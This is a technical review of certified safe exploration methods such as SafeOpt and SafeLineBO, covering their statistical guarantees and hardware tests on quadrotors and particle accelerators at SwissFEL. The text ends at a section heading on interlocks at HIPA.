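# Hardware experiments with certified safe exploration on robots and physical systems

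## What the guarantee says and what a hardware test can show

Certified safe exploration is a family of methods for improving a machine by experiment without breaking it. A computer proposes new settings, the machine runs with them, and a statistical model of the results determines which settings may come next. Under stated assumptions, the methods are mathematically guaranteed to keep the probability that any trial breaks a safety limit below a level the user chooses beforehand. Researchers have tried them on machines including quadrotors, particle accelerators, industrial drives, robot arms and legged robots.

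The need for safe exploration arises in control engineering. A controller is the program that turns sensor readings into commands for motors, valves or magnets. It usually has a few adjustable numbers, such as gains, which set how strongly it reacts to an error. Engineers can get a first guess at these numbers from a model of the machine, but the model leaves out things such as time delays or the inner workings of a bought-in component, so they do the final tuning on the machine itself, where a bad setting can make it sluggish or, worse, unstable.

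Bayesian optimization automates this tuning, often within tens of trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to pick the next trial. The plain method tends to pick settings far from the starting controller because those yield the most information. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) worked out that the plain method would have begun with gains that make their small quadrotor unstable. Safe Bayesian optimization requires every trial, not only the final result, to respect the limits.

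### The model and the safe set

The usual model is a Gaussian process (GP). For every setting a it gives a predicted value μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which is small near settings that the machine has already tried and large far from them. How quickly it grows depends on the kernel, the part of the GP that states how strongly the function values at two settings are related. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the Matérn kernel:

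k(a, a′) = κ² (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r), with r = |a − a′| / ℓ

Here κ is the standard deviation before any data arrive. The lengthscale ℓ says how far a setting must move before the function value can change much. If the GP starts from a prediction of zero everywhere, its predictions after some trials are

μ(a) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y and σ²(a) = κ² − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

where y holds the measured values, k the kernel values between a and the past trials, K the kernel values among the past trials, I the identity matrix and s the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

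The safe set, {a : μ(a) − βσ(a) ≥ limit}, contains every setting whose pessimistic prediction still meets the limit. The multiplier β, which some papers write as √β, is the confidence width. Before the first trial there are no data for identifying safe settings, so the engineer must supply a safe seed, one or more settings known from simulation or experience to be safe.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm on which most of this work builds. In each round, SafeOpt computes the safe set and marks two kinds of settings within it. Some could still turn out best, because their optimistic prediction, μ + βσ, is at least as high as the highest pessimistic prediction. Others could enlarge the set, because an optimistic result there would qualify some outside setting as safe. The algorithm then tries the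 marked setting with the widest gap between its optimistic and pessimistic predictions, adds the measurement to the GP and repeats. The original version used a separate bound on the function's slope to grow the safe set. The quadrotor version dropped that bound and used only the GP, as in the formula above.

For example, suppose a machine has one adjustable gain, with 1.0 as the safe seed and 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 as the alternatives. A score measures how well the machine follows its commands, and it must not fall below 0. Let κ = 1, ℓ = 0.5, s = 0.1 and β = 2. The machine runs at 1.0 and scores 1.0. The kernel value between 1.0 and 1.1 is 0.952, so the prediction at 1.1 becomes 0.952 × 1.0 / 1.01 = 0.94, and the variance there falls to 1 − 0.952² / 1.01 = 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.32. The pessimistic prediction is 0.94 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.30, which is above 0, so a gain of 1.1 now counts as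 safe even though nobody has tried it.

SafeOpt tries 1.1 next because the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic predictions is 1.28 there, compared with 0.40 at the seed. Suppose the score at 1.1 is 0.8.

| Gain | μ and σ after the trial at 1.0 | Pessimistic prediction | μ and σ after the trial at 1.1 | Pessimistic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.99, 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.98, 0.10 | 0.79 |
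| 1.1 | 0.94, 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.81, 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 | 0.84, 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.64, 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1.3 | 0.71, 0.70 | −0.68 | 0.50, 0.49 | −0.47 |

The second trial narrowly brings the gain 1.2 into the safe set. If the score had been 0.7, the pessimistic prediction at 1.2 would have been −0.06 and that gain would have stayed outside the set.

The safe set depends as much on the assumptions as on the data. With the same machine and the same first measurement, raising β from 2 to 3 puts the lower confidence bound at a gain of 1.1 at −0.02, which excludes that gain from the set. With a lengthscale of 0.25, the bound is −0.24. The safety limit must also be somewhat below the seed's own score, as Berkenkamp and colleagues point out, since otherwise no neighbour can ever qualify. Because the set grows only outwards from the seed, a better gain on the far side of an unsafe stretch may stay out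 of reach. The guarantee therefore covers only the best setting that the search can reach safely from the seed.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended the original proof from one safety limit to several. Their result, in words: with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the entire run is unsafe, if

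- every setting in the safe seed really is safe;
- each safety function has a norm, measured with the chosen kernel, of at most a known number B;
- the measurement noise averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution of the assumed size;
- the confidence width β is at least the value that the theorem computes from B, the noise and δ.

The user picks δ, say 5%, and it covers all trials together. The probability comes from the noise alone. The function can be any function whose norm is at most B, even one an adversary picked, but it must stay fixed during the run, so the basic theorem doesn't cover a machine that wears or warms up.

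The guarantee's condition on the norm limits how tall and jagged a function can be by the standards of the kernel. One can build functions by adding kernel-shaped bumps, each centred on some setting and multiplied by a weight, and the norm measures how much weight a function needs. With the example's kernel, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1, while any function that drops from +1 at a gain of 1.0 to −1 at a gain of 1.1 has a norm of at least 6.5. Setting the bound at B = 2 therefore means assuming that the machine has no such drop.

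A larger promised bound B makes the search more cautious, because the theorem requires β to be B plus a term for the noise. For the first trial of the example, with a norm of at most 2 and δ = 5%, the extremely conservative formula of Sui and colleagues gives a multiplier of about 136. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a much tighter formula, which gives 5.3. Even with that multiplier, only gains within about 0.05 of the seed would count as safe, so a search in steps of 0.1 would never leave its starting point.

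Practitioners have therefore mostly replaced the computed width with a constant such as 2 or 3. Fiedler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a heuristic of this kind. The theoretical guarantee no longer holds under such a heuristic. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a constant width roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. If the GP is an accurate description, a setting whose pessimistic prediction at β = 2 lies exactly on the limit has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials with that risk would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation. Trials deeper inside the safe set carry less risk.

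Fiedler and colleagues tested the constant β in simulation. They generated a random function, gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and a valid bound on the slope, set β = 2, and ran the search 10,000 times with fresh noise and random safe starting points. In 2,862 runs, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting. Fiedler and colleagues call the test conditions relatively benign, but their method produced functions with norm 10, for which the theorem requires β to be above 10. It is hard to say whether the functions that describe real machines have norms that large, because nobody measures them.

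The norm bound is the weak point of the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers cannot at present derive one from the knowledge they usually have. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a bound makes the search overly cautious, while too low a bound may let unsafe trials through. It proposes estimating the norm from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that does so. Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety only on known bounds on the function's slope and the size of the noise. Control engineers can at least interpret these two bounds, and can sometimes get them from physics or a good simulator.

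A hardware experiment therefore tests whether the assumptions, together with the constant width the experimenters chose, were close enough to the truth on one machine. The theorem itself is established by proof. A violation shows that an assumption or the chosen width was wrong, or that the run was one of the rare failures the guarantee allows. A run without violations is harder to interpret, because the assumptions may have been right, but the search may also have stayed far from danger, or the limit may have been so strict that little could go wrong. A few dozen trials without violations are also weak evidence that the failure probability is small.

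### Four outcomes that papers mix

What counts as a failure also differs from paper to paper. For example, a chemical reactor might have a declared temperature limit of 200 °C and a warning light that comes on at 190 °C. A trial that reaches 195 °C has passed the warning limit, but the guarantee still holds. A trial that reaches 203 °C is a constraint violation, even if nothing is damaged. If an automatic protection system (an interlock) cuts the heating, the outcome is an interlock stop, and if the vessel cracks, the outcome is damage.

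The guarantee covers only constraint violations, and the other three outcomes need not coincide with them. The declared limit may be well short of any physical danger, so that crossing it does no harm. An interlock may respond to a quantity that the algorithm does not model and stop a trial that the GP predicted to be safe. The theorem also refers to the true value of the safety function, while an experimenter sees only a noisy measurement, so a reading near the limit can suggest a violation at a safe setting or hide a real one.

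The methods differ in which of these outcomes they try to prevent. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) separates three problems. Constrained Bayesian optimization requires only the final setting to meet the limits and accepts violations on the way, while safe Bayesian optimization requires every trial to meet them. Under crash constraints, a trial may fail and return no usable score, for example because an operator or an automatic safety function aborted it, and the algorithm has to learn from the failure alone. For a robot that can fall over without harm, Fiedler and colleagues consider a crash-aware method the better choice, since allowing a few falls may lead to a better controller.

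### The size of the record

The September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 studies in which each step of the optimization ran a controller on a physical machine. Of these, 57 used the plain method and 16 used safe exploration. Another 10 dealt with unknown constraints, 9 with a context (a measured condition, such as surface roughness, that the algorithm does not choose) and 5 with crash constraints. A study can appear in more than one category. The great majority tuned fewer than ten parameters, and 26 of the 110 used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small quadrotors.

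The reviewers searched titles and abstracts for "Bayesian optimization" in the leading robotics and control journals and conferences, as ranked by Google Scholar, and kept papers published in 2025 or earlier. They then added papers from other venues but did not claim to be exhaustive, so the count of 16 is a minimum. It leaves out, for instance, *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022), which tuned up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints on two accelerators in Switzerland. The criteria also exclude studies of machines that learn a model of their own motion and plan safely with it, unless the machines also tune a controller using Bayesian optimization.

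In another respect, the count of 16 overstates the evidence, because it counts papers rather than independent experiments. The list includes both quadrotor papers by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, and the longer paper reports the same 30-trial experiment as the shorter one.

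## Tuning quadrotor flight controllers

Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the 30-trial experiment in the two quadrotor papers as the first application of safe Bayesian optimization to a real robot. A quadrotor suits such a test because bad gains can make it crash within seconds. It has no natural tendency to stay level, so it flies only as long as a controller keeps correcting it. Flights are also short, so researchers can run dozens of trials. The experiments in this section adjust a controller's settings between flights, unlike drone experiments in which the vehicle learns a model of the disturbances acting on it.

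### Thirty flights with two gains

The vehicle was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a consumer drone. Overhead cameras measured its position, velocity, tilt and angular velocity. The drone's own on-board controller turns a desired tilt into motor commands, and its inner workings are proprietary. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the layer above it, which controls position in one horizontal direction:

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂ẋ

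Here u is the desired pitch angle, x the position, r the target position and ẋ the velocity. The gain k₁ sets how hard the drone tilts towards its target, and k₂ sets how strongly it brakes. Useful gains are negative under this sign convention, since a positive k₁ tilts the drone away from the target.

Both gains could range from −0.6 to 0.1, on a grid of 10,000 combinations. The range deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The safe seed was (−0.4, −0.4), a stable controller that performed poorly. Lowering the gains further also makes the drone unstable, so the seed had unsafe settings on both sides.

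In each trial the target jumped by 1 m and the drone had 5 seconds to follow. The score added up penalties over 350 time steps:

C(a) = −Σ (eᵀQe + Ru²)

The vector e holds the position error, velocity, pitch and angular velocity, while Q and R are weights. A perfect flight would score 0, and every real flight scores less. The safety limit compared each controller with the first one, a₀:

J(a) = C(a) − 0.95 C(a₀) ≥ 0

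Taken literally, this formula rules out the first controller. If that controller scores −100, then J(a₀) = −100 + 95 = −5, which is below the limit, and only controllers at least 5% better would count as safe. The longer paper explains that the limit should exclude controllers that perform significantly worse than the first one, so the formula probably contains a sign error, and the intended limit was slightly below the first controller's score.

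The search used a confidence width of β = 2 and a lengthscale of 0.05 for both gains. The first three trials stayed close to the seed, which gave the GP enough data to identify a small safe region. The next trials spread out and enlarged that region, and the last ones tested small changes around the best gains. None of the 30 trials fell below the threshold. The first controller responded poorly to the jump, while the final one moved the drone to its target quickly and smoothly.

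A limit this close to the seed's own score is strict, since a controller 10% worse than the seed would have violated it but probably still have flown. The experiment therefore shows that the GP's bounds held on this drone for 30 flights, but not how close any of those flights came to a crash. The plain method would have chosen (0.1, 0.1) first, which is unstable, but Berkenkamp and colleagues report no flights with that method.

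### Replacing the slope bound

The slope bound in the original SafeOpt is a Lipschitz constant, L. The algorithm counts an untried setting a′ as safe if some setting a in the safe set satisfies

l(a) − L|a − a′| ≥ 0

where l(a) is the pessimistic prediction at a, measured from the limit. In the worked example of the previous section, the seed at a gain of 1.0 had a pessimistic prediction of 0.79. With L = 5, every gain within 0.16 of the seed would count as safe. With L = 10 the distance shrinks to 0.08, and the gain 1.1 drops out.

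Engineers rarely know L, and a wrong value makes the search either too cautious or unsafe. The ratio of κ to the lengthscale already builds an assumption about slope into the kernel, so Berkenkamp and colleagues removed L and tested the GP's pessimistic prediction at a′ directly. They proved that the safety guarantee still holds without L, but the proof that the search eventually explores everything it can safely reach no longer applies.

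The change also allows settings to leave the safe set during a run. In the original algorithm, the bounds can only tighten, so a setting stays in the set once it qualifies. The practical version recomputes the bounds after every flight, so a worse-than-expected measurement can remove any setting except the seed.

Without L, finding the settings that could enlarge the set takes more computing. For each candidate, the program adds an imaginary measurement equal to the optimistic prediction, refits the GP and counts how many settings outside the set would then qualify. Berkenkamp and colleagues shortened this step by checking only candidates more uncertain than every possible best setting, starting with the most uncertain and stopping at the first that could enlarge the set. A laptop then needed well under a second per trial.

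### The crash with the nonlinear controller

The longer paper goes on to a more sophisticated controller, which first computes the acceleration that the drone needs:

ẍ = (1/τ²)(x_des − x) + (2ζ/τ)(ẋ_des − ẋ)

It then solves the equations of motion for the tilt that produces this acceleration. The two settings are the time constant τ, which sets how quickly the drone should correct its position error, and the damping ratio ζ, which sets how strongly it resists overshooting. The seed was τ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8. Small changes in τ have a large effect because the formula squares it. The controller multiplies the position error by 1.2 at τ = 0.9 and by 11 at τ = 0.3.

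The task was again a 1 m jump, but the score now measured only the root-mean-square (RMS) tracking error, a kind of average distance between the drone and its target position. The safety limit again referred to the first controller, this time with a factor of 0.75. (This formula also has a sign problem as printed, since it would give worse flights higher scores.)

When tracking error was the only constraint, the search moved towards smaller time constants, and the GP classified values down to τ = 0.3 as safe. Time constants this small produce high gains, which amplify measurement noise. The search ended in a serious crash, and Berkenkamp and colleagues aborted the experiment.

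The problem was the definition of safety. The theorem's guarantee covers only the quantity that the engineer specifies, and aggressive controllers have low tracking error because they bring the drone to its target sooner. The first experiment's score also penalized tilt, angular velocity and control effort, so a violently shaking drone would have scored badly and the performance limit could also serve as a safety limit. The new score omitted those penalties. With more data or a better kernel, the model would only have predicted more accurately that aggressive controllers track well.

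Berkenkamp and colleagues do not give the tracking error of the crashed flight. If the drone fell within the 5 seconds, the error was probably large and may also have exceeded the declared limit. Even then, tracking error is a poor warning signal, because it can keep shrinking as the gains rise until the drone suddenly loses control. Angular velocity is more useful because it grows as the drone begins to oscillate, giving the GP a trend to learn from before a crash.

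They therefore added a second constraint, limiting the angular velocity to 0.5 rad/s (about 29 degrees per second). A separate GP modelled the distance to this limit, and a setting had to satisfy both constraints to enter the safe set. The search now stopped before reaching the dangerous time constants. It explored higher damping ratios instead, which allowed a slightly smaller τ within the limit, and found its best controller there.

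The drone can hardly make the jump at less than 0.4 rad/s, so the new limit usually left a margin of less than 0.1 rad/s, no larger than the standard deviation that the GP assumed for the measurement noise. The limit was low enough to keep the search well away from the region of the crash, but a single reading near the limit was not enough to tell reliably whether a controller met it.

### Circles, and speed as a context

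Next the drone flew circles of 1 m radius at 1 m/s, with the same controller and limits of 0.2 m on RMS tracking error and 0.5 rad/s on angular velocity. The drone always faced the centre of the circle, so in an ideal flight its roll and pitch would hardly change, and rapid rotation indicated a problem. The first controller reacted too slowly, so the drone lagged behind the moving target and flew too small a circle. The search found a lower time constant with which the drone followed the circle much better, and every trial stayed within both limits.

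Gains that are safe at one speed may be unsafe at another. Running a separate search for every speed would waste flights, so Berkenkamp and colleagues treated speed as a context. The GP then predicts the outcome for each combination of gains and speed, with a kernel that multiplies two similarities:

k((a, z), (a′, z′)) = k_a(a, a′) × k_z(z, z′)

One flight is informative about another only if their controller settings and speeds are both close. The lengthscale for speed was 0.25 m/s. If the speed kernel has the same Matérn form as the others, flights with the same settings have a correlation of 0.85 when their speeds differ by 0.1 m/s, 0.48 when they differ by 0.25 m/s, and 0.03 when they differ by 0.8 m/s. Data from flights at 1 m/s therefore provide almost no information about flights at 1.8 m/s, so the drone had to reach that speed in stages.

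At each step, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose the highest speed at which the GP already predicted at least one safe controller. Starting with data from the 1 m/s flights, they safely reached 1.8 m/s. At that speed, a circle of this radius requires 3.2 times the sideways acceleration needed at 1 m/s, which pushed the motors to their limits. Small time constants gave the closest tracking at low speed but became unsafe at high speed, where the search settled on larger ones. The best controller at 1.8 m/s only just met the tracking limit, and any higher speed would have broken it.

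The guarantee covers all contexts jointly, provided that at least one safe setting is already known for each context when it occurs. The experimenters could ensure this because they chose the speed themselves, but the weather and the state of an ageing battery cannot be chosen in the same way. If a context occurs with no known safe setting, the algorithm has to stop and request one from an expert.

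### More parameters with particle swarms

The first experiment's grid had 100 values per gain, which gives 10,000 combinations for two gains and 100 million for four. A coarser grid does not help, because neighbouring points must be close enough for the GP to infer the safety of one from the other. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Particle Swarms for Safe Adaptive Controller Tuning* (Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) replaced the grid with a particle swarm search.

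A particle is a candidate setting that moves through the parameter space inside the computer, while the drone waits. At each step its velocity v becomes

αv + r₁(z − x) + r₂(z̄ − x)

where x is the particle's present position, z the best safe position it has found and z̄ the best that any particle in its swarm has found. The factor α keeps some of the old motion, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers.

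One swarm looks for uncertain settings near the edge of the safe set, where a good result could enlarge it. Another looks for uncertain settings that might be the best. A third finds the highest pessimistic prediction, which the second swarm uses for comparison. All particles start from settings already classified as safe, and a penalty pushes them back when the GP's pessimistic prediction falls below the limit. The drone then tests the more uncertain of the first two swarms' proposals. The swarms may miss the most informative setting, but the safety test is unchanged.

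Duivenvoorden and colleagues used the method on an AR.Drone 2.0 with an L1 adaptive controller. This controller predicts how the drone should move, attributes any difference between the predicted and actual motion to disturbances, and corrects for the slowly changing part of those disturbances. They first tuned two settings for horizontal flight: the cutoff frequency, which separates the slow part from the fast, and the response speed specified by the predictor.

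The drone flew circles 3 m in diameter. The score was −500 times the mean squared radial error, with a safety limit of −25, equivalent to an RMS error of 22 cm. The first controller scored −16.97 (18 cm) and the best one −2.80 (7.5 cm). The search found the best controller at the 43rd trial and stopped at the 187th, when the remaining uncertainty had dropped below a preset level.

Some of these trials broke the safety limit, which Duivenvoorden and colleagues say happened "occasionally", without giving a count. They attribute this to the lengthscale of 0.6, which they had made relatively large to speed up the search. The parameter range in their plot is only about four lengthscales wide in each direction, compared with 14 in the first AR.Drone experiment, so each flight qualified a much larger neighbourhood as safe. These were constraint violations by the theorem's definition, although Duivenvoorden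 and colleagues report no crashes and call the trials safe. The limit of −25 came from earlier experiments in which it had produced safe flights, and it evidently left some room before a crash.

The second experiment added the two corresponding settings for vertical flight and a height change of 0.5 m along the circle. Choosing the next trial took less than half a second, compared with several minutes with the grid method. Duivenvoorden and colleagues stopped the search after 100 trials, by which point the score had improved from −14.60 to −7.34.

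The improvement came from better control of height. The horizontal settings had started at the best values from the first experiment, and the horizontal error was larger at the end than at the start. To save flights, the GP modeled the effects of the horizontal and vertical settings on the score as independent. The larger horizontal error may mean that this assumption was wrong, but the unfinished search or measurement noise could also explain it. Particle swarms reduce the computation, but the number of flights needed to learn about the parameter space still grows exponentially with the number of parameters unless the GP includes some structure like this independence.

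### When the drone changes during use

Experimenters can easily treat speed as a context because they know it. A drone can also change in ways nobody measures, through wear or a new load, and the basic theorem does not cover such changes. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2024) proposed a way to detect them from the flight scores alone.

Their algorithm runs SafeOpt for a fixed number of rounds and then keeps the controller with the best predicted score. After every round, during and after learning, it compares the measured score with the GP's prediction μ. It declares that the drone has changed if

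|score − μ| > c(¾σ + ¼s)

where σ is the GP's standard deviation at the current setting, s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and c is a multiplier that grows slowly with the number of rounds since the last reset. The theoretical version uses c(σ + s). Holzapfel and colleagues shrank it because the full threshold becomes so large over time that it could miss real changes.

The test is much more sensitive after learning than during it. Suppose that c = 4, a plausible value for the tenth round, and s = 0.016, as in the experiments. At a well-explored setting with σ = 0.01, a deviation of 0.046 triggers a reset, but at a little-known setting with σ = 0.3, the deviation must exceed 0.92. The scores were scaled so that the factory gains scored between −1 and 0, so at the little-known setting the drone would have to perform drastically worse than predicted before the algorithm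 reacted.

After detecting a change, the algorithm returns to the factory gains for the next round. It discards all older data, sets a new safety limit relative to the factory gains' score under the new conditions, and begins exploring again. Because the switch happens between rounds, it cannot save a flight that is already going wrong. The safety proof therefore needs three strong assumptions: the factory gains are safe under all conditions, every relevant change is detected, and the gains in use when a change occurs keep the drone at least barely stable. The third assumes that the drone survives the flight in which conditions change, which is the most dangerous one.

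The experiments tuned four gains of the position controller on a Crazyflie 2.1, a miniature quadrotor. Each gain could range from 0 to 10, and many combinations were unstable. The score depended on how closely the drone passed a series of waypoints. Battery life limited each test to 16 or 20 rounds, and the change always came after the learning phase. Holzapfel and colleagues compared their algorithm with two versions of plain SafeOpt, one that stopped learning after the same number of rounds and one that never stopped.

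| Change | Rounds (learning) | Event-triggered SafeOpt | Plain SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a figure eight to an hourglass shape | 20 (9) | No reset | Same performance if it stopped learning, marginally better by the end if it did not |
| From a flat figure eight to one with height changes | 16 (7) | Best controller in the last round | Worse if it stopped learning |
| Attitude controller's gains cut to 40% | 20 (9) | No crashes | 2 crashes in 10 for each version |

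The hourglass test shows that the algorithm can ignore an unimportant change instead of relearning everything. In the third test, the cut weakened the inner controller that holds the drone's tilt, which has much the same effect as the software assuming the wrong resistance to rotation. Old measurements could then make dangerous gains look safe.

The crash counts favour the event-triggered version, but they are small. If it also had ten runs and all three versions were equally likely to crash, all four crashes would fall on the two plain versions about 18% of the time. The performance curves also leave out the failed runs, which makes plain SafeOpt look better than it was. The simulations give clearer evidence that the event-triggered version is safer than the version that never stopped learning. With a milder cut to 65%, the version that never stopped learning crashed in all 50 runs, while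 the event-triggered version never crashed. The version that had stopped learning did not crash either, so in that test the danger came from continuing to explore with outdated data.

The hardware tests also violated the theorem's assumption that measurement errors in different rounds are independent. The gains used in one round influenced the next, even though Holzapfel and colleagues paused between rounds. They link the crashes of the version that had stopped learning to this effect.

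### Quadrotor tests from 2025 and 2026

Some recent quadrotor experiments tune controllers without a safe set. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, adjusts the gains while the drone is flying. Its algorithm runs 500 times a second on the on-board processor of a Crazyflie 2.0 and uses derivatives from a mathematical model to update the gains. The experiments compared it with gains that experts had tuned by hand over several days, and included changing wind and a heavy payload, for which the experts' gains were not tuned. The online method can respond during a flight, whereas the event-triggered algorithm has to wait for the round to end.

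*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents a method that allows crashes and learns from them. A person watches two flights, says which was better and reports any crash, so the method needs no numerical score. The algorithm ranks crashed settings below every successful one. This steers later trials away from settings similar to those that crashed, but it does not guarantee safety.

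They used it to tune backflips on a Crazyflie 2.1 by adjusting two settings for the timing of the ascent and the recovery. Three members of the laboratory each ran 15 trials. One came to prefer a small flip, another a round one and the third a fast one. Each crashed the drone two or three times. The median crashed trial took 75 seconds including the reset, compared with 25 seconds for a successful one, so a typical crash added about 50 seconds. With so short a delay, strict safety during the search has little benefit unless crashes also wear out the drone.

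Menn and colleagues compared their method with SafeOpt only on artificial functions, where about half of all settings counted as crashes. When SafeOpt had the correct kernel settings, it rarely crashed but found no better solutions than random search because it explored little. On standard test functions, where its kernel settings were rough guesses, it sometimes failed to leave its first safe region, and it crashed slightly more often than the method with crash feedback.

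## Tuning particle accelerators under beam-loss limits

An operator loses less than a minute when a miniature quadrotor crashes. A mistake on a particle accelerator can do much more damage, and the accelerator has many more settings. It speeds up a beam of charged particles with electric fields and guides the beam with magnets, and particles that stray from the path hit the machine. The beam at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center (LANSCE) in New Mexico reaches 800 kW. *Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators* (Williams, Scheinker and colleagues, 2023) warns that such a beam can instantly burn a hole in the pipe, which destroys the vacuum and irradiates nearby parts.

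Interlocks are meant to cut the beam before it does such damage. Restarting the machine takes time, so a tuning method that keeps triggering them is of little use. Accelerators need repeated tuning because their components drift with temperature and age. LANSCE needs weeks of tuning during each year's maintenance period and hundreds of hours more during operation.

The main tests of safe Bayesian optimization took place on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The Swiss Free Electron Laser (SwissFEL) sends electrons through undulators, rows of magnets that make the electrons emit very short X-ray pulses. Electrons lost from the beam slowly demagnetize the undulators. Around 100 settings can strongly affect the beam. The High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) produces a 1.3 MW proton beam, which shuts off if a single loss signal exceeds its limit.

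### A search along straight lines

With 16 magnets, a grid as fine as the one in the first quadrotor experiment would have 10³² points, far too many for SafeOpt. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, replaced the large search with a series of searches along straight lines. They called the method LineBO, or SafeLineBO when it uses SafeOpt to search each line.

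The version that Kirschner and colleagues developed for their 2022 study has two phases, which it repeats until the operator stops it. The program first rescales the allowed range of each of the d settings to run from 0 to 1. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Starting from the best known combination of settings, it runs 2d trials inside a ball of radius 0.1 around that combination.
2. Using these data, the GP predicts the best safe combination in the ball. The direction from the old best combination to the new one becomes the search direction.
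3. The program runs ten trials along the line through the new best combination. It updates the best combination before each trial, and the trial may lie at most 0.1 away from it.
4. It returns to the first step with the best combination found on the line.

One round takes 20 trials with five magnets and 42 with 16.

In both phases, a combination counts as safe only if the GP's pessimistic prediction for every loss signal is below the limit by a chosen margin, typically 10%. The first candidate for the next trial is the safe combination with the highest optimistic prediction for performance. If a more promising combination lies outside the safe set, the safe combination closest to it becomes a second candidate, because a trial there could expand the safe set. The program tries the second candidate when its loss signals are more uncertain than the first candidate's performance.

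The step limit is needed because accelerators use feedback loops to correct the beam continuously. At HIPA, these loops regulate the beam's current and position, and they must settle before a measurement is reliable. After a large change in the magnet settings, they take longer to settle and may fail to keep up.

The 2019 version has no such limit. It can pick directions at random, change one setting at a time, or estimate the direction of steepest improvement from a few small moves around the current point. The published steps do not check these small moves against the safe set, so the guarantee covers only the trials on the lines. The 2022 version checks trials in both phases.

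### What the lines save and what they cost

The method mainly reduces computation, because the program compares only 300 points on a line, however many settings the machine has, and 500 randomly drawn points in the ball. The safe set on a line is also simple, since in SafeOpt it is an interval that can grow only at its ends. All lines share one GP, so measurements from earlier lines still inform later ones. During the search, operators can also plot the predictions along a line to see which stretch the GP predicts is safe, which they could not do in 16 dimensions.

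The number of trials needed on one line does not depend on the total number of settings, but the number of lines does. If performance near the optimum is shaped like a perfectly round bowl, a line in a random direction closes on average 1/d of the remaining gap, where d is the number of settings. About 36% of the gap then remains after 16 lines with 16 settings, or after 40 lines with 40 settings. Long, narrow bowls take more lines. This growth is manageable, but it applies only near an optimum. The number of lines needed to find the best region of the whole space grows exponentially with the number of settings that affect performance. Settings with no effect do not add to this number, which helps at SwissFEL because some of its parameters are redundant.

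Because LineBO searches along straight lines, it can also miss safe settings that SafeOpt would reach. If the safe set is U-shaped, with the search starting in one arm and the optimum in the other, the direct line between them passes through unsafe settings. SafeOpt can follow the bend, but LineBO may get stuck. Kirschner and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice if there are no limits close to the optimum.

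If the GP wrongly classifies a setting as safe and the measurement shows otherwise, a program with a small step limit may find no safe setting within reach. Kirschner and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier safe point and restarting with a shorter lengthscale.

### Tests at SwissFEL up to 2019

Early tests at SwissFEL tuned the path of the electrons through the undulators. Mutny, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *News from SwissFEL*, reported tuning up to 12 parameters at once. They first scanned individual parameters to choose the GP's settings and an initial safe set. They then deliberately detuned the machine and were able to return it to the optimum.

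The 2019 tests tuned between 5 and 40 settings, selected by machine experts, to raise the energy of the X-ray pulses. The safety limit was a minimum pulse energy, which scientists need when the machine is tuned during their experiments. Breaking that limit dims the X-rays but damages nothing. The tests had no limit on beam loss because, as Kirschner and colleagues explain, the loss monitors were unavailable for technical reasons. A companion paper by Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues, *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL*, adds that losses were not a major concern with the chosen parameters.

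One experiment compared LineBO, run without a safety limit, with a scan of one parameter after another and with Nelder-Mead, a standard method that moves a small group of trial points away from the worst one. All three started from the same detuned state. LineBO adjusted 24 target positions for the beam, each within 80 micrometres of its starting value. It reached a higher pulse energy than the other two methods, and did so faster, but limited machine time allowed only two runs each of LineBO and Nelder-Mead.

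The next experiment compared the safe variant, SafeLineBO, with the unsafe one, LineBO, again with 24 settings. LineBO repeatedly tried settings that gave less than the minimum pulse energy, while SafeLineBO kept to the limit. SafeLineBO also achieved the better result, and after 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, it had exceeded the pulse energy of the previous expert setting. The limit helped the search because it applied to pulse energy, the same quantity being maximized, so avoiding unsafe settings also kept SafeLineBO from wasting trials on poor ones. A limit on beam loss may not help in this way.

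The largest test combined the 24 beam positions with 5 focusing magnets and the gap widths of 11 undulator sections, for a total of 40 settings. In a single run, LineBO reached good values after about 800 steps, which again took 15 minutes. The papers do not mention a comparison between the safe and unsafe variants on all 40 settings.

### Interlocks at HIPA

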